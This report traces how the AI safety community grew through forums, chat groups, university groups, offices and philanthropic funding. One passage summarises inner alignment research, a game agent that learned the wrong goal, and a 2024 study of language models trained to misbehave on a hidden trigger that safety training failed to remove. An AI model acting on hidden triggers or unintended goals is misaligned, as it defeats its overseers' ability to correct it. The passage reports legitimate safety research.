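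AE Studio replied that it had asked how promising each cause was, while the EA Survey asked how to divide resources. AE Studio's survey was also meant for effective altruists who did not do technical alignment work, which alone would lower support for work on AI risk. AE Studio agreed that Rethink Priorities' results were a better guide to action, and those results do seem more reliable on this question. They suggest that the effective altruists most likely to take a job in AI safety care about it more than the movement's average member does.

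## How did the community's online forums and chat groups grow?

In 2016 LessWrong, the community's oldest forum, was in decline. By the end of 2018 a new team had relaunched it. Two sister sites were also running on the same software by then: the Alignment Forum, for technical researchers, and a rebuilt Effective Altruism (EA) Forum. Dozens of chat groups have since appeared, mostly on Discord and Slack. LessWrong's operator counted 4.2 million users in 2025, several thousand times the number of people who work on AI safety full-time. The site's moderators now spend much of their time deciding which newcomers' posts to publish.

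### LessWrong's decline and recovery

LessWrong grew out of Overcoming Bias, a group blog that Yudkowsky, the economist Robin Hanson and others started in 2006. When Yudkowsky moved to the new site in 2009, he seeded it with a long series of daily essays on reasoning, known as the Sequences. According to *A Brief History of LessWrong*, these essays attracted a large community of readers and writers.

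The site relied heavily on a few authors. Around 2013 Yudkowsky turned mainly to fan fiction, and Scott Alexander, another regular contributor, began publishing most of his work on his own blog. By 2015 activity had fallen to a fraction of its peak, according to the EA Forum's wiki, and some users declared the site dead.

In 2017 a team led by Oliver Habryka took over LessWrong and rebuilt it from scratch. It was the site's first full-time team, and it later became Lightcone Infrastructure, a non-profit in Berkeley. Lightcone's 2024 fundraising appeal, *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people*, says that most measures of activity had grown four- to fivefold since 2017 and were about twice the old site's peak. If both figures are right, activity in 2017 was still 40% to 50% of that peak, so the site was more active than people said.

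Many of the measures peaked in 2023. Lightcone attributes this to ChatGPT, Yudkowsky's list of reasons to expect AI to kill everyone, and his article in *TIME*. Traffic fell in 2024, then reached a new high in 2025, with almost twice as many users as the year before and 22 million page views.

These figures are a poor measure of the size of the AI safety community, because LessWrong also covers subjects such as genetics and economics, and web analytics can count one person several times. Post counts are also an imperfect measure. Users published 748 posts in November 2025, but 212 of them came from a residency in which 41 writers had to publish something every day.

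### How the forums work

On all three forums, readers vote posts and comments up or down. The votes affect how prominently a post appears and add up to its author's reputation score, called karma. Votes from users with more karma count for more. When LessWrong relaunched, a vote's weight was the base-5 logarithm of the voter's karma, so a user with 25 karma had a vote worth 2 and a user with 15,625 had a vote worth 6.

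Weighted voting makes it harder for a crowd of new accounts to take over a discussion. But people earn karma by writing things that established users like, so those whose views already fit in gain more say over what others read.

The Alignment Forum opened on 29 October 2018, after a trial that began in July. According to the EA Forum's wiki, it replaced the Agent Foundations Forum, a site from about 2015. One of its main goals was to help new people start technical research, according to MIRI's *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum* (2018), and it launched with three series of introductory posts. But it was also meant to give established researchers a place to talk without explaining the basics each time.

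The designers tried to do both by restricting who could post and letting everyone read. *Welcome & FAQ!*, the Forum's 2021 guide, describes the arrangement:

- Between 50 and 100 members can post without review. They can also promote anyone's LessWrong post or comment to the Alignment Forum.
- Everything on the Alignment Forum automatically appears on LessWrong too, where anyone with an account can respond.
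- Since August 2021, non-members have been able to submit work directly. The post goes up on LessWrong at once, and the Forum decides within three days whether to accept it. Anyone it rejects gets at least a one-sentence explanation.

The Forum usually offers membership only after several existing members are excited about someone's work, so working on alignment professionally isn't enough to become a member.

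By 2021 several hundred researchers had contributed about 2,000 posts and 9,000 comments, or roughly two posts and nine comments a day. Before the launch, 34 invited testers had predicted that together they would write about one post and three comments a day. The Forum had 50 to 100 members in 2018 and reported the same range in 2021, so most of the several hundred contributors must have got in through promotion or review. The restricted membership therefore excluded fewer people than it might seem, although newcomers still needed a member or administrator to notice them. More recent figures are lacking, and in August 2026 the Forum's About page, *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?*, still carried the 2021 numbers.

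The Forum's guide presents voting and comments as a faster form of peer review. A journal asks a few experts to assess a paper before publication, while a forum publishes it immediately and lets any reader point out mistakes. This can work very well, as when readers noticed that McAleese had counted Apart Research twice. But nobody has to check a forum post, and an obscure technical argument may never be read carefully. Since 2019, Lightcone has also run an annual review to pick out the best posts on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, according to *Lightcone Infrastructure*, a page on the crowdfunding site Manifund.

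The EA Forum dates from 2014, and the Centre for Effective Altruism relaunched it in 2018. To attract good writing, the centre planned monthly prizes of $1,000, $500 and $200, as well as reading lists like LessWrong's (*Additional plans for the new EA Forum*). The forum covers global poverty and animal welfare as well as AI safety. Many AI safety writers post on both the EA Forum and LessWrong, as McAleese did with his headcount.

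### From a forum series to laboratory experiments

"Risks from Learned Optimization", by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, is a good example of research that spread through the forums. It came out in 2019 as both a paper and a series of posts. It describes how training can go wrong even if developers reward exactly the behaviour they want. Training searches for a model that scores well, and that model may itself pursue a goal. The goal could lead to good scores during training but differ from the one the developers intended, and the difference might show up only when the model meets a new situation. Researchers call this the inner alignment problem.

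Rohin Shah of DeepMind said the work replaced "relative (public) silence" on the problem with an actual conversation. In August 2020 Rafael Harth, an independent writer, published a much simpler explanation on LessWrong. One researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute began recommending it as an alternative to the original series.

Experiments followed. In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues published a conference paper about an agent that had learned to play a video game in which a coin always lay at the far end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end. It had learned to go to the end, which had earned the same reward as getting the coin. In 2024 Hubinger, by then at Anthropic, led a study in which researchers trained language models to behave well until they saw a particular trigger. Standard safety training failed to remove the hidden behaviour.

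It is hard to say how much of this depended on the forums, because Hubinger's work was also a paper that researchers could have found elsewhere. The forums clearly helped to explain it and gave people a place to argue about it. They seem to have mattered more for "What Failure Looks Like", an influential essay by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano about how people might gradually lose control to AI systems. Christiano had his own blog, but according to Lightcone he wrote this essay only for the Alignment Forum.

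Lightcone goes further and claims that the vast majority of such work would never have been published without the Forum. It made this claim while asking for donations, and it chose the testimonials that support it, but some of them describe specific changes. MIRI had decided not to publish most of its research, yet MIRI's Rob Bensinger said in 2021 that LessWrong had encouraged him to polish and publish dialogues that had been private.

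Lightcone also says that understanding the field from public writing took more than 200 hours in 2017, if it was possible at all, and 20 to 30 hours by 2020. These are guesses, but Shah agreed that the teaching materials had improved, from "0.1 to 3 out of 10". He had written one of the introductory series himself, so he was not a neutral judge, but even his later rating was low.

The Forum did not keep its introductions up to date. One reader who arrived in late 2021 started with "Embedded Agency", MIRI's illustrated series on agent foundations, because it was first on the reading list, and found it a confusing introduction to the subject. Others later pointed out that the list had nothing on interpretability, which by 2023 was the largest subfield at the main conferences.

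### Chat groups and volunteer projects

Chat groups are better suited to quick questions and joint projects than the forums are. They are also much harder to measure, because conversations scroll away and few groups publish membership figures. The best guide to them is *Communities*, a directory on the website AISafety.com, which rates how active each group is but does not say how many people belong to it. These are some of the groups in its March 2026 edition:

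| Group | Platform | What people do there | Activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| EleutherAI | Discord | Open AI research, much of it on alignment | Very active |
| Rob Miles AI Safety | Discord | Discuss AI safety and write answers for AISafety.info | Very active |
| Mech Interp Discord | Discord | Work on interpretability projects and read papers | Very active |
| Alignment Jams | Discord | Take part in Apart Research's hackathons | Very active |
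| BlueDot Impact Community | Slack, by invitation | Keep in touch after or during BlueDot's courses | Very active |
| AISafety.com Reading Group | Discord and Facebook | Discuss a paper or essay every two weeks | Active |
| Alignment Ecosystem Development | Discord | Build websites and other tools for the field | Active |
| AI Safety Discussion | Facebook | Discuss AI advances, mainly among people who know the field | Semi-active |

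EleutherAI began on Discord in 2020, and its volunteers went on to train and release their own language models at a time when few people outside companies could study a large one. Rob Miles's server grew up around his YouTube channel about AI safety, so it reaches people who may never have heard of LessWrong. The interpretability server is more for collaborative research, with regular check-ins on members' projects.

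Discord seems to have largely replaced Facebook for this kind of discussion. The directory lists the two general AI safety discussion groups and a careers group on Facebook as only semi-active. There are also groups in other languages, including a French Discord server and a Spanish-language Slack for effective altruists and rationalists.

Volunteers do much of the work of connecting these groups. Alignment Ecosystem Development builds and maintains AISafety.com, finds tasks for people who want to help, and hosts the reading group on its server. The website maps more than 100 local groups and lists courses, events and funders. Robertson, one of its maintainers, says such lists are useful at first but tend to go out of date. Newcomers who keep finding dead links may well give up, so the team goes through most of the lists every three months and checks for new events twice a week.

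The directory also includes groups that campaign about AI. PauseAI wants political leaders to create a way to halt the development of the most powerful systems, and organises through local chapters, Discord, WhatsApp and several other platforms. ControlAI wants a worldwide ban on artificial superintelligence until people know how to control it. Members of the Torchbearer Community write to legislators. People can belong to both a campaign and a research group, and most of the alignment researchers AE Studio surveyed also wanted to slow AI down. But the campaigns recruit the public to apply political pressure, and counting their members as part of the research community would make it look much larger than it is.

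### LessWrong tightens its rules

In April 2023 Raymond Arnold, a LessWrong moderator, announced stricter rules in *LW Team is adjusting moderation policy*. He wrote that the site had always attracted newcomers, but recent ones seemed to come mainly to discuss AI and to be less interested in the site's standards of argument. Traffic had doubled in a year, according to figures posted in the discussion of the announcement, and the quality of new submissions had dropped.

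The team planned to start requiring new users to earn a small amount of karma before voting, and hiding their comments until a moderator approved them, within a day or so. Over the next month it also began rejecting some first posts, with an explanation, and displaying them in a public archive that it introduced in *[New] Rejected Content Section*. Arnold proposed a default limit of one comment a day and one post a week for users who had not yet earned karma.

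The moderators held posts about AI to a higher standard than most others because there were so many. They expected authors to know the basic arguments, including the orthogonality and instrumental convergence theses from *Superintelligence*. Someone whose first post fell short might need to read for about 16 hours, then think about one unanswered question for four hours, before trying again. Arnold compared the site to a university, which has room for undergraduates but does not admit everyone who applies.

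In *LW moderation* (2023), another moderator, who posts as Ruby, gave the clearest reasoning for the change. He ranked contributions from 0 (spam) to 7 (work by the best researchers). Until then the site had accepted almost anything at or above level 2, the level for posts that were reasonably well written or at least sincere. He wanted a threshold between 2.5 and 4, which would exclude many confused posts and possibly beginners' questions.

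Ruby accepted that he would make mistakes wherever he set the threshold, either turning away some good writers by being strict or letting in more bad posts by being lenient. When there are few newcomers, leniency does little harm because established users can answer the bad posts and teach the people who wrote them. With ten times as many newcomers, the same policy could let bad posts crowd out everything else. He therefore thought the right standard depended on how many people were arriving, and he was preparing for a larger influx.

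Users disagreed about almost every part of this. Some worried that extra steps would drive away the people LessWrong wanted, since a busy expert has little reason to wait for a moderator's approval. One argued that a new user's first few comments reveal too little to judge them on subtle qualities. Others wanted stricter rules, and one thought newcomers should absorb 80% to 100% of the Sequences, the site's core readings of more than half a million words, before taking part.

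The most heated argument was about who could criticise the rules. Some users suggested basing them on a guide to good discussion by Duncan Sabien, a prominent contributor. But LessWrong let authors ban people from commenting on their posts, and Sabien had banned several of his critics. Said Achmiz, one of them, argued that nobody should trust rules that their opponents had not been free to discuss. The moderators agreed that everyone should be able to comment on any official version, though they would make the final decision themselves. Achmiz had a good point about the process, though it did not show that the guide was flawed. A related thread about his dispute with Sabien attracted 560 comments, and Habryka's 2025 post announcing that he was banning Achmiz attracted 399, according to *LW moderation*, LessWrong's index of posts on the subject.

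Groupthink was a more general worry. Arnold himself wrote that there was "something sketchy about rejecting criticism". The moderators replied that they would reject people for repeating familiar arguments, such as that one could simply unplug a dangerous AI, but would welcome a good challenge to a basic assumption. A moderator who shares that assumption may struggle to tell the difference. The public archive helps because anyone can search it for good posts that the team rejected, but it doesn't show how many people read the rules and never submitted anything.

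Some newcomers preferred rejection to criticism. One found the downvotes and criticism on his first posts jarring, and said he would rather have had a clear refusal with some friendly advice. Ruby became uneasy about excluding beginners' questions entirely, so the team directed these to special threads where established users could choose to answer.

### Posts written by AI

The amount of new content submitted to LessWrong more than tripled in 2025, partly because of AI, and much of it broke the site's rules on AI-generated text. Lightcone estimated that chatbots were recommending the site to hundreds or thousands of people a day. Chatbots were also helping these people write long, fluent posts with little substance, so moderators could no longer treat fluency as a rough sign that an author had put in some effort.

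LessWrong barred first-time writers from using any AI-written text, according to *Policy for LLM Writing on LessWrong*. Established users could use AI as an assistant but could not post its output with only light editing. A later version of the policy required them to mark AI-written passages. In the discussion of *New LessWrong editor also an update to our LLM policy*, one author objected that the requirement would have put a warning label on several of his popular research posts, which he had written with substantial help from a model. He said he would have broken the rule or published the posts on a personal blog instead. The EA Forum labels posts that a detection program identifies as AI-written and lets authors dispute the label.

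### What has moved elsewhere

Nobody seems to have measured how much discussion has left the forums, so the evidence is mostly individual cases. Scott Alexander moved most of his writing to his own blog more than a decade ago, and other writers now publish on Substack, where they control the comments and can charge subscribers. Anthropic's interpretability researchers publish on their own website. Many researchers announce papers and argue about them on X, and many academic authors submit their work directly to conferences. Yet Lightcone said in 2024 that most of the high-quality alignment research on LessWrong appeared nowhere else, which suggests that the forums have kept much of their original role as the field has grown.

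The Alignment Forum puts a post, the objections to it and the author's replies on one page, and keeps them there. A newcomer can read a lab's blog just as easily, but usually can't see what other experts think is wrong with it. On X, they can see some of the criticism if they already know whom to follow, but a useful exchange may be hard to find a month later.

Private Slack channels are worse for outsiders, who can't read them. Some restrictions are reasonable, since people discuss unfinished work more freely among colleagues. BlueDot's Slack is open to anyone who gets onto one of its courses. But labs and research groups hold many of their conversations on internal channels, and someone without a job or mentor in the field may not know which questions those groups have already settled. A student in Nairobi can now find far more to read than in 2017, and can join the interpretability server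 immediately. But the student will probably find it harder to get an experienced researcher to read their first piece of work, because so many other people are asking.

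## How did university groups, city groups and shared offices spread?

In mid-2022, about 16 university groups ran substantial AI safety activities, and most of them were effective altruism groups. The number grew to about 30 by November 2022 and about 70 by autumn 2024, when many were separate from effective altruism. City groups, shared offices and regular workshops spread over the same years. The number of groups is a poor guide to how much they do, because they may range from a group with an office and a hundred members to one that depends on one student who is about to graduate.

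### Why student groups separated from effective altruism

Effective altruism groups ran most of the early AI safety courses at universities. Many used AGI Safety Fundamentals, a syllabus that the researcher Richard Ngo drew up in 2021. At Georgia Tech, the effective altruism group took 33 people through it in spring 2022. About 30 of them were new to the group, so AI safety could evidently attract students whom effective altruism had not. About 15 came out of the course planning to work on AI safety.

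Students at Harvard started a separate AI safety group that same spring. In *Announcing the Harvard AI Safety Team*, they argued that a group focused only on AI would have a clearer purpose, have more room for people with different motives, and be able to present alignment as an interesting research problem as well as an important one. But the new group benefited a lot from the old kind of outreach. Organisers had just spent a semester handing out *The Precipice*, Toby Ord's book on existential risk, and running reading groups and weekly dinners. The founders then invited people they already knew were interested in AI safety, and nearly all of them joined.

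The founders acknowledged that some students the group introduced to AI might later help build harmful systems. Any group that recruits people by showing them how interesting the technology is runs this risk, which is hard to measure.

By 2024 many organisers wanted some distance from effective altruism. At a workshop that August, nine opposed sharing social events or coworking sessions with the local effective altruism group, and three or four were in favour. Some worried about the movement's reputation, or that students curious about AI would stay away. Others pointed out that the two groups often had the same organisers and that joint events kept people motivated. Almost all the organisers thought publicity should mention catastrophic risks, but most opposed being as gloomy in public as they might be in private.

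### What groups do in a semester

Most groups build the semester around an introductory course, which they call a fellowship but is closer to a reading group. MIT's group, MIT AI Alignment (MAIA), began an eight-week course in late September 2026. Sections of about ten people meet weekly over dinner with two facilitators to discuss the evidence that models can be misaligned, technical approaches to safety, policy and careers. According to MAIA's *Get Involved*, the course has no homework and requires no background. The Harvard group, which has since renamed itself the AI Safety Student Team (AISST), asks for familiarity with neural networks and reinforcement learning in its *Introductory Technical AI Safety Fellowship*.

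Harvard's group deliberately assigns no homework. Since it began, its members have read in silence for about half of each two-hour meeting, so that everyone has done the reading before the discussion starts. Many other groups assign reading to do at home, and many of their students don't do it.

The Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative published unusually full figures for its courses in 2025–26:

| Course | Applications | Accepted | Of those, in person |
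|---|---|---|---|
| Technical, autumn | 150 | about 58 | 28 |
| Policy, autumn | 94 | about 22 | 5 |
| Technical, spring | 88 | 68 | 50 |
| Policy, spring | 27 | 21 | 11 |

Together, the technical and policy courses received 359 applications and had about 169 places. Roughly half of the technical participants and 85% of the policy participants finished, about 100 people in total. A year earlier, the group had offered only a technical course, which received just over 160 applications. Technical applications grew by about half, and the new policy course accounts for the rest of the increase.

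Policy courses at Harvard and MIT also kept a larger share of their students. In autumn 2022, 14 of 15 people stayed in the two governance reading groups, compared with about 60 of 130 in the technical course. Some technical students may leave because they find the material too hard or too dull. Selective admission to policy courses may also explain the difference, since Georgia Tech accepted fewer than a quarter of its autumn policy applicants.

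Organisers have drawn opposite lessons from the dropouts. The Harvard and MIT organisers found that students' favourite topic was interpretability, which came in weeks seven and eight, after many had left, so they decided to introduce technical material sooner. Georgia Tech's organisers now want less technical detail and more on strategy and why AI safety matters. Both could be right about their own students, because doctoral students in mathematics may need a different opening from second-year undergraduates.

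Groups also hold talks, hackathons and research projects. The eight talks that Georgia Tech's group held in 2025–26 were among its more popular activities, with a median of about 45 people attending in person and ten online in the spring. A year earlier, the group organised an AI safety track at a campus hackathon, and about half of those who submitted an entry later took the course or became active members.

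Finding something useful for students to do after the course is harder. About 40 people joined Georgia Tech's groups for learning technical skills, and only two still work with the organisation. The organisers also set up six research projects and expect two to produce something publishable, both much later than planned. Few professors there work on AI safety, so the students had trouble finding supervisors.

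In *Lessons from a year of university AI safety field building*, Yixiong and Parv estimated that fewer than 20% of Georgia Tech's course participants became engaged members, but more than 90% of engaged members and organisers had taken the course. Over the following year, more than 15 members got paid fellowships or full-time jobs, which the group calls an exceptional result. Almost everyone who did well had expressed an interest in AI safety early on, so the course may be better at finding people who already care about the subject than at persuading those who don't. Finding them is still useful if they would otherwise have had nobody to talk to.

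### How the Harvard, MIT and Berkeley groups grew

In September 2022, about 15 Harvard and MIT students were meeting weekly to read alignment papers, and three months later they had two large organisations. According to *Update on Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment*, more than 230 people applied for their introductory course and about 130 enrolled. The groups also paired 20 students with research mentors, opened an office at Harvard and held two retreats.

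More than a dozen organisers each put in over ten hours a week, the equivalent of at least three full-time jobs. Nearly all the facilitators had done research on the subject they were teaching, and many were doctoral students. The organisers promoted the course through advanced mathematics and computer science classes and asked well-connected students to message their friends. Few universities have so many alignment researchers nearby, so other groups would find this hard to copy.

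Open Philanthropy's *Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative Student AI Safety Groups* lists a $1.17 million grant for the two groups' operating costs, paid through a local non-profit that supports both. The groups now have members as well as course participants. MAIA's members don't have to be MIT students, but they must live in the Boston area and have taken the introductory course or have equivalent experience. Members get an office, computing power and weekly research discussions.

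The Berkeley AI Safety Initiative for Students (BASIS) grew mainly through research. In spring 2023 it matched 38 participants with 12 researchers from organisations such as Anthropic, Redwood Research and CHAI (BASIS, 2023). Its organisers had borrowed the idea from student groups at Stanford and Oxford. They opened the programme to other universities that autumn, and it became SPAR, now one of the field's largest research training programmes.

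BASIS also offers a student-taught course and ran five research projects in autumn 2024. In early 2026 it held a national AI policy hackathon, with an online round followed by an invitation-only final in Berkeley. Good Ventures, the foundation behind many of Open Philanthropy's grants, lists $227,000 in funding for the group.

### Pathfinder and the search for founders

Most student groups have far less money. Their main source of support is now Pathfinder, a programme run by Kairos, a non-profit founded in mid-2024 to bring more people into AI safety. At first Kairos offered organisers a few weeks of mentoring, while Open Philanthropy funded their groups. In July 2025 Open Philanthropy handed most of this funding over to Kairos, which began providing both. Kairos said at the time that each group would get $500 to start with, then more once its organisers had drawn up a budget with an experienced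 mentor. Effective altruism groups have to apply elsewhere, so the split that began in 2022 now extends to funding.

Pathfinder has grown from 15 organisers a semester to more than 100, according to Kairos (2026). In autumn 2025 it had 65 fellows at 51 universities in 11 countries, according to Kairos's profile on the jobs site Idealist. At least 37 of those universities must have had only one fellow receiving the training, though other students may have helped to run the groups there.

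With $50 million in new funding, Kairos plans to pay regional organisers who each support several groups, and to arrange residencies where organisers learn from established groups. It is also paying for the AI Safety Seeding Initiative, which two former group founders launched in July 2026 to start groups at universities without one.

Chin and Rodskog, who run the initiative, found that only 37 of the top 100 American universities had an AI safety group. Even among the top 30, about 200,000 students attended a university without one. They argue that new groups are rare because a founder must have discovered AI safety alone, know that support exists and be willing to do a lot of work. A founder also becomes "the AI safety person" on campus, usually with nobody to share the job.

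The initiative looks for potential founders on LinkedIn, Reddit and Discord, and asks people in the field for names. It offers promising students a 20-minute call, then helps them find co-organisers, build a website and apply to Pathfinder. It may also lend a new group an organiser for its first semester. Its published list has 36 priority universities and colleges, all in the United States, although its founders say they are starting to expand abroad.

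Chin and Rodskog's evidence that more groups would help is weaker than their evidence that groups are missing. They rely partly on the 2023 survey of career influences, which has a selection problem, and partly on the success of the groups at Harvard, MIT and Berkeley. Those universities have unusually strong computer science departments and many safety researchers nearby, and at least two of the groups had offices and staff. A new group at a small college in Iowa will have none of these. Georgia Tech's group is a more encouraging example because it did well in a city with few other AI safety organisations.

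Organisers also disagree about whether undergraduates can become useful soon enough. In 2025 Yixiong and Parv planned to market less to undergraduates, because a first-year student would need at least two years to gain the skills for a technical job, while many graduate students only needed to change research topics. An organiser at the University of Chicago replied that student groups matter most if advanced AI is more than five years away, so they should plan for that case. Students who expected it sooner tended to drop out, and three at Chicago had done so.

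Kairos now thinks the most promising people in its programmes will take five to nine months to have an impact, down from its earlier estimate of one to three years. The new estimate covers only about the top 30% of people in Pathfinder and the top 10% in SPAR. Kairos thinks these people are moving faster mainly because they feel more urgency, and some are leaving university to start work. The estimate supports investing in the best students, but it is weak evidence about the typical member of a new group.

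### City and national groups

AISafety.com's map shows 100 or more groups, most of them probably at universities. A group can appear on that map or on the Sri Lankan group's list without having met recently.

University groups and city groups often overlap. Georgia Tech's group is the largest AI safety organisation in Atlanta, and people who weren't students made about a fifth of the applications to its courses. The Cambridge AI Safety Hub (CAISH) in England brings together undergraduates, graduate students and professionals, and holds a winter workshop for them, according to its *Membership Application*. The AI Safety Initiative Groningen in the Netherlands is named after its city, but it got its funding from an Open Philanthropy scheme for university groups, according to its *About us*.

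City groups are useful to people who have left university, such as a software engineer who wants to change careers. They are also harder to run than student groups, because the organiser usually has to find a venue and many of the people who might come have jobs and families. A student organiser has a club fair every autumn, free rooms and thousands of potential members within walking distance.

AI Safety Collab, a project of the European Network for AI Safety (ENAIS), tries to reduce this work by having local groups run the same introductory course at the same time. ENAIS handles applications and administration, while local organisers look after participants. For the course that began in early 2026, groups could sign up in about 15 minutes, and groups outside Europe could join.

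A shared course lets two volunteers in a small city offer something they couldn't have organised alone. But the facilitators were unpaid because ENAIS lacked the money. Yixiong and Parv thought paying facilitators was a worthwhile way to attract qualified people, and students at Georgia Tech said that a facilitator's knowledge of AI safety was among the most useful things about the course. So a shared course can spread quickly but still vary a lot in quality between cities.

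### Shared offices

Having an office may have helped Harvard's group keep its students in the first semester. MIT's group had no office and met in different classrooms, and far more of its students dropped out of its course. The organisers thought the lack of an office was partly to blame, but MIT's course also started later and fewer groups of friends took it together. Open Philanthropy later gave $151,678 to lease space for the Harvard group. Both groups now have offices that members can use at any hour.

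The organisers of Georgia Tech's AI safety group met about eight professors individually, and one result was a free conference room for coworking and courses.

Berkeley is the main centre for professional researchers' shared offices. Lightcone, which runs LessWrong, opened one there in August 2021 for people working on existential risk, effective altruism and rationality, and closed it in March 2023. Oliver Habryka and Ben Pace of Lightcone explained that the office had helped the surrounding community grow, and that they were no longer confident this was good. Habryka thought parts of the community had helped speed up the development of dangerous AI. Their trust in the community had also been damaged by the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been a leading effective altruist donor.

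Their argument applies to student groups as well, because anyone who makes a community easier to join is betting that it does more good than harm. Most field-builders accepted that risk, and other shared offices continued or opened, including Constellation and FAR.Labs in Berkeley. The London Initiative for Safe AI, which opened in 2023, has housed Apollo Research, BlueDot Impact and several training programmes. Singapore has a smaller hub. These offices mostly give desks to staff of resident organisations, people on fellowships, and independent researchers whose work they have vetted.

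A shared office mainly helps an established organisation save on rent and administration, but it also gives independent researchers colleagues, who may be the only people to read their drafts or tell them about jobs before they are advertised. In 2025 GovAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI, tried offering coworking space and networking events at its new London office. Researchers far from any hub would probably gain most from a shared office, but one only makes sense in a city with a fair number of researchers.

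### Workshops and conferences

The field's early conferences were for established researchers. In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute followed its Puerto Rico meeting with a larger one at Asilomar, California, where participants drew up 23 principles for developing AI. Events have since become more specialised. FAR.AI, the research non-profit behind FAR.Labs, has held alignment workshops close to major machine-learning conferences so that academics already travelling to them can attend. ControlConf, a conference on AI control, has been held in Berkeley.

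Student groups run smaller events for people deciding on a career. Two retreats held by the Harvard and MIT groups in late 2022 had 85 attendees in total, including guests from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. Several participants at each said they had become much more likely to pursue a career in alignment or a related field. The two groups now hold a joint retreat every semester. Organisers also hold their own gatherings. Open Philanthropy's *Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative AI Safety Field Building* lists $78,000 for one that lasted several days.

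In 2026 Kairos took over the Global Challenges Project, a series of workshops for people considering careers in AI safety and biosecurity. Kairos expected to hold six in-person workshops between June and November, with about 30 people at each. That is roughly 180 places, more than the number of people who took Georgia Tech's courses in a year, although a workshop is much shorter than a course.

Kairos calls such workshops the best method it knows for getting people who have already heard of AI safety to start working on it full-time. This is plausible, since attendees spend a weekend with researchers and can ask them questions about jobs that a reading list doesn't cover. But the people who apply are already considering the change, and many would have made it anyway. Kairos has not published a comparison with similar people who didn't attend.

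### Groups that disappear when their organisers leave

In late 2022 a student commented on the Harvard and MIT organisers' post that they had just helped start an AI safety group at the University of Southern California (USC). In July 2026 USC was on Chin and Rodskog's list of universities that needed a founder. So was New York University, where the effective altruism group had run AI safety activities in 2022. Chin and Rodskog may have missed a small group, but both efforts more likely faded after the people behind them left.

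Leadership handovers must be frequent. If organisers lead a group for two years on average, 70 groups need 35 new leaders every year. If one handover in five failed, seven groups would close each year, and seven new ones would be needed to keep the total steady. A list that included the new groups but never removed the closed ones would keep growing even while the number of active groups stayed the same.

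The best organisers are also the ones AI safety organisations most want to hire, so a group's success can make turnover worse. Parv, who helped write Georgia Tech's advice in 2025, had become chief of staff at METR by July 2026. Yixiong and Parv advise groups to write down how they do everything, from booking rooms to contacting speakers, because most of a group's impact may come after its current leaders leave. Georgia Tech's group also pairs each new organiser with an experienced one for regular conversations.

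Counting groups can also understate growth. Georgia Tech still had one group after its technical applications rose by half, and Harvard and MIT went from one reading group to two large organisations in one semester. The number of people who finish a course each year would be a better measure of activity, but few groups publish it. A simpler fix would be to count only groups that have met in the past semester and note how many have survived at least one change of leader.

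## Who paid for the growth, and what set it off?

Philanthropists paid for most of the organisations dedicated to AI safety. Well over half of their money came from Open Philanthropy, which changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Its grants were already large in 2017, years before the field began to grow quickly, so money alone doesn't explain the timing. The number of safety papers rose sharply after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and governments started hiring in 2023. But donors were reacting to the same advances in AI as everyone else, so it is hard to say how much of the growth their money caused.

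### What Open Philanthropy gave

| Year | Published AI safety grants | The funder's own total for technical safety, security and field-building |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | $1.2 million | – |
| 2016 | $6.6 million | – |
| 2017 | $43.2 million | – |
| 2018 | $4.3 million | – |
| 2019 | $63.8 million | – |
| 2020 | $19.6 million | – |
| 2021 | $90.8 million | – |
| 2022 | $118.7 million | – |
| 2023 | $46 million | – |
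| 2024 | $63.6 million | $168 million |
| 2025 | about $400 million | $351 million |
| 2026 | – | over $1 billion (expected) |

The published figures up to 2024 come from *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* and readers' comments on it. The 2025 figure comes from *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026), and the last column comes from Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026).

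The published series fluctuates because it counts each multi-year grant in full in the year of the award. For example, it counts all of a five-year, $11 million grant to CHAI in 2021. The figures are also approximate. Those for 2017 to 2023 add up to $386 million, but the text of *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* gives a total of $336 million.

80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* makes the growth look even steeper by comparing more than $400 million from Coefficient in 2025 with about $9 million from all donors in 2017. The $9 million figure seems to come from the Centre for Effective Altruism's *Changes in funding in the AI safety field*, which was published on 1 February 2017, so it must have been a forecast. Open Philanthropy alone went on to award more than four times that amount in 2017, though much of the money was for later years.

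There are at least four figures for what Open Philanthropy gave in 2024. *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding* found $28 million in published technical grants by October, 68% of it for evaluations and benchmarks. The funder's own figure for technical safety over the whole year is $46 million, according to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). The two larger figures in the table cover more kinds of work, and the $168 million probably also includes grants that the funder published late or not at all. Giving doubled between 2024 and 2025 on the funder's own figures, but comparing figures from different columns would give a fivefold rise.

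Funding has since grown much faster. Coefficient Giving committed $352 million in August 2026, slightly more than in all of 2025. Its largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. Redwood Research, which works on AI control, is due to get more than $70 million over two years. Coefficient Giving had warned in March that its AI giving might not rise dramatically in 2026.

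Field-building has grown on a similar scale. Kairos, which supports student groups and runs SPAR, received $50 million from Coefficient for two years. That is $25 million a year, more than half the total of Open Philanthropy's published grants to the whole field in 2023. Kairos had three staff in January 2026 and expects 18 by the end of the year. It is enlarging its existing programmes and building a database through which organisations can share information about promising applicants, with the applicants' consent. It also plans to open an incubator for new non-profit projects in early 2027.

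### How much depends on one funder

Most of Coefficient's money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna, through their foundation Good Ventures. These are the main funders in *AI safety funder bulletin*, which describes many of its numbers as best guesses:

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy, which mainly advises large donors | $60 million | $350 million |
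| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
| Macroscopic, a Swiss non-profit | $30 million | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | $35 million | $30 million |
| Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) | – | $3 million |

Coefficient accounts for about three-quarters of the 2025 money in the full list, and a little over half of what the listed funders expect to give in 2026. The 2026 share is uncertain because the Longview figure is double what Longview moved in the first half of the year, and because the OpenAI Foundation funds a broad programme that includes cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people.

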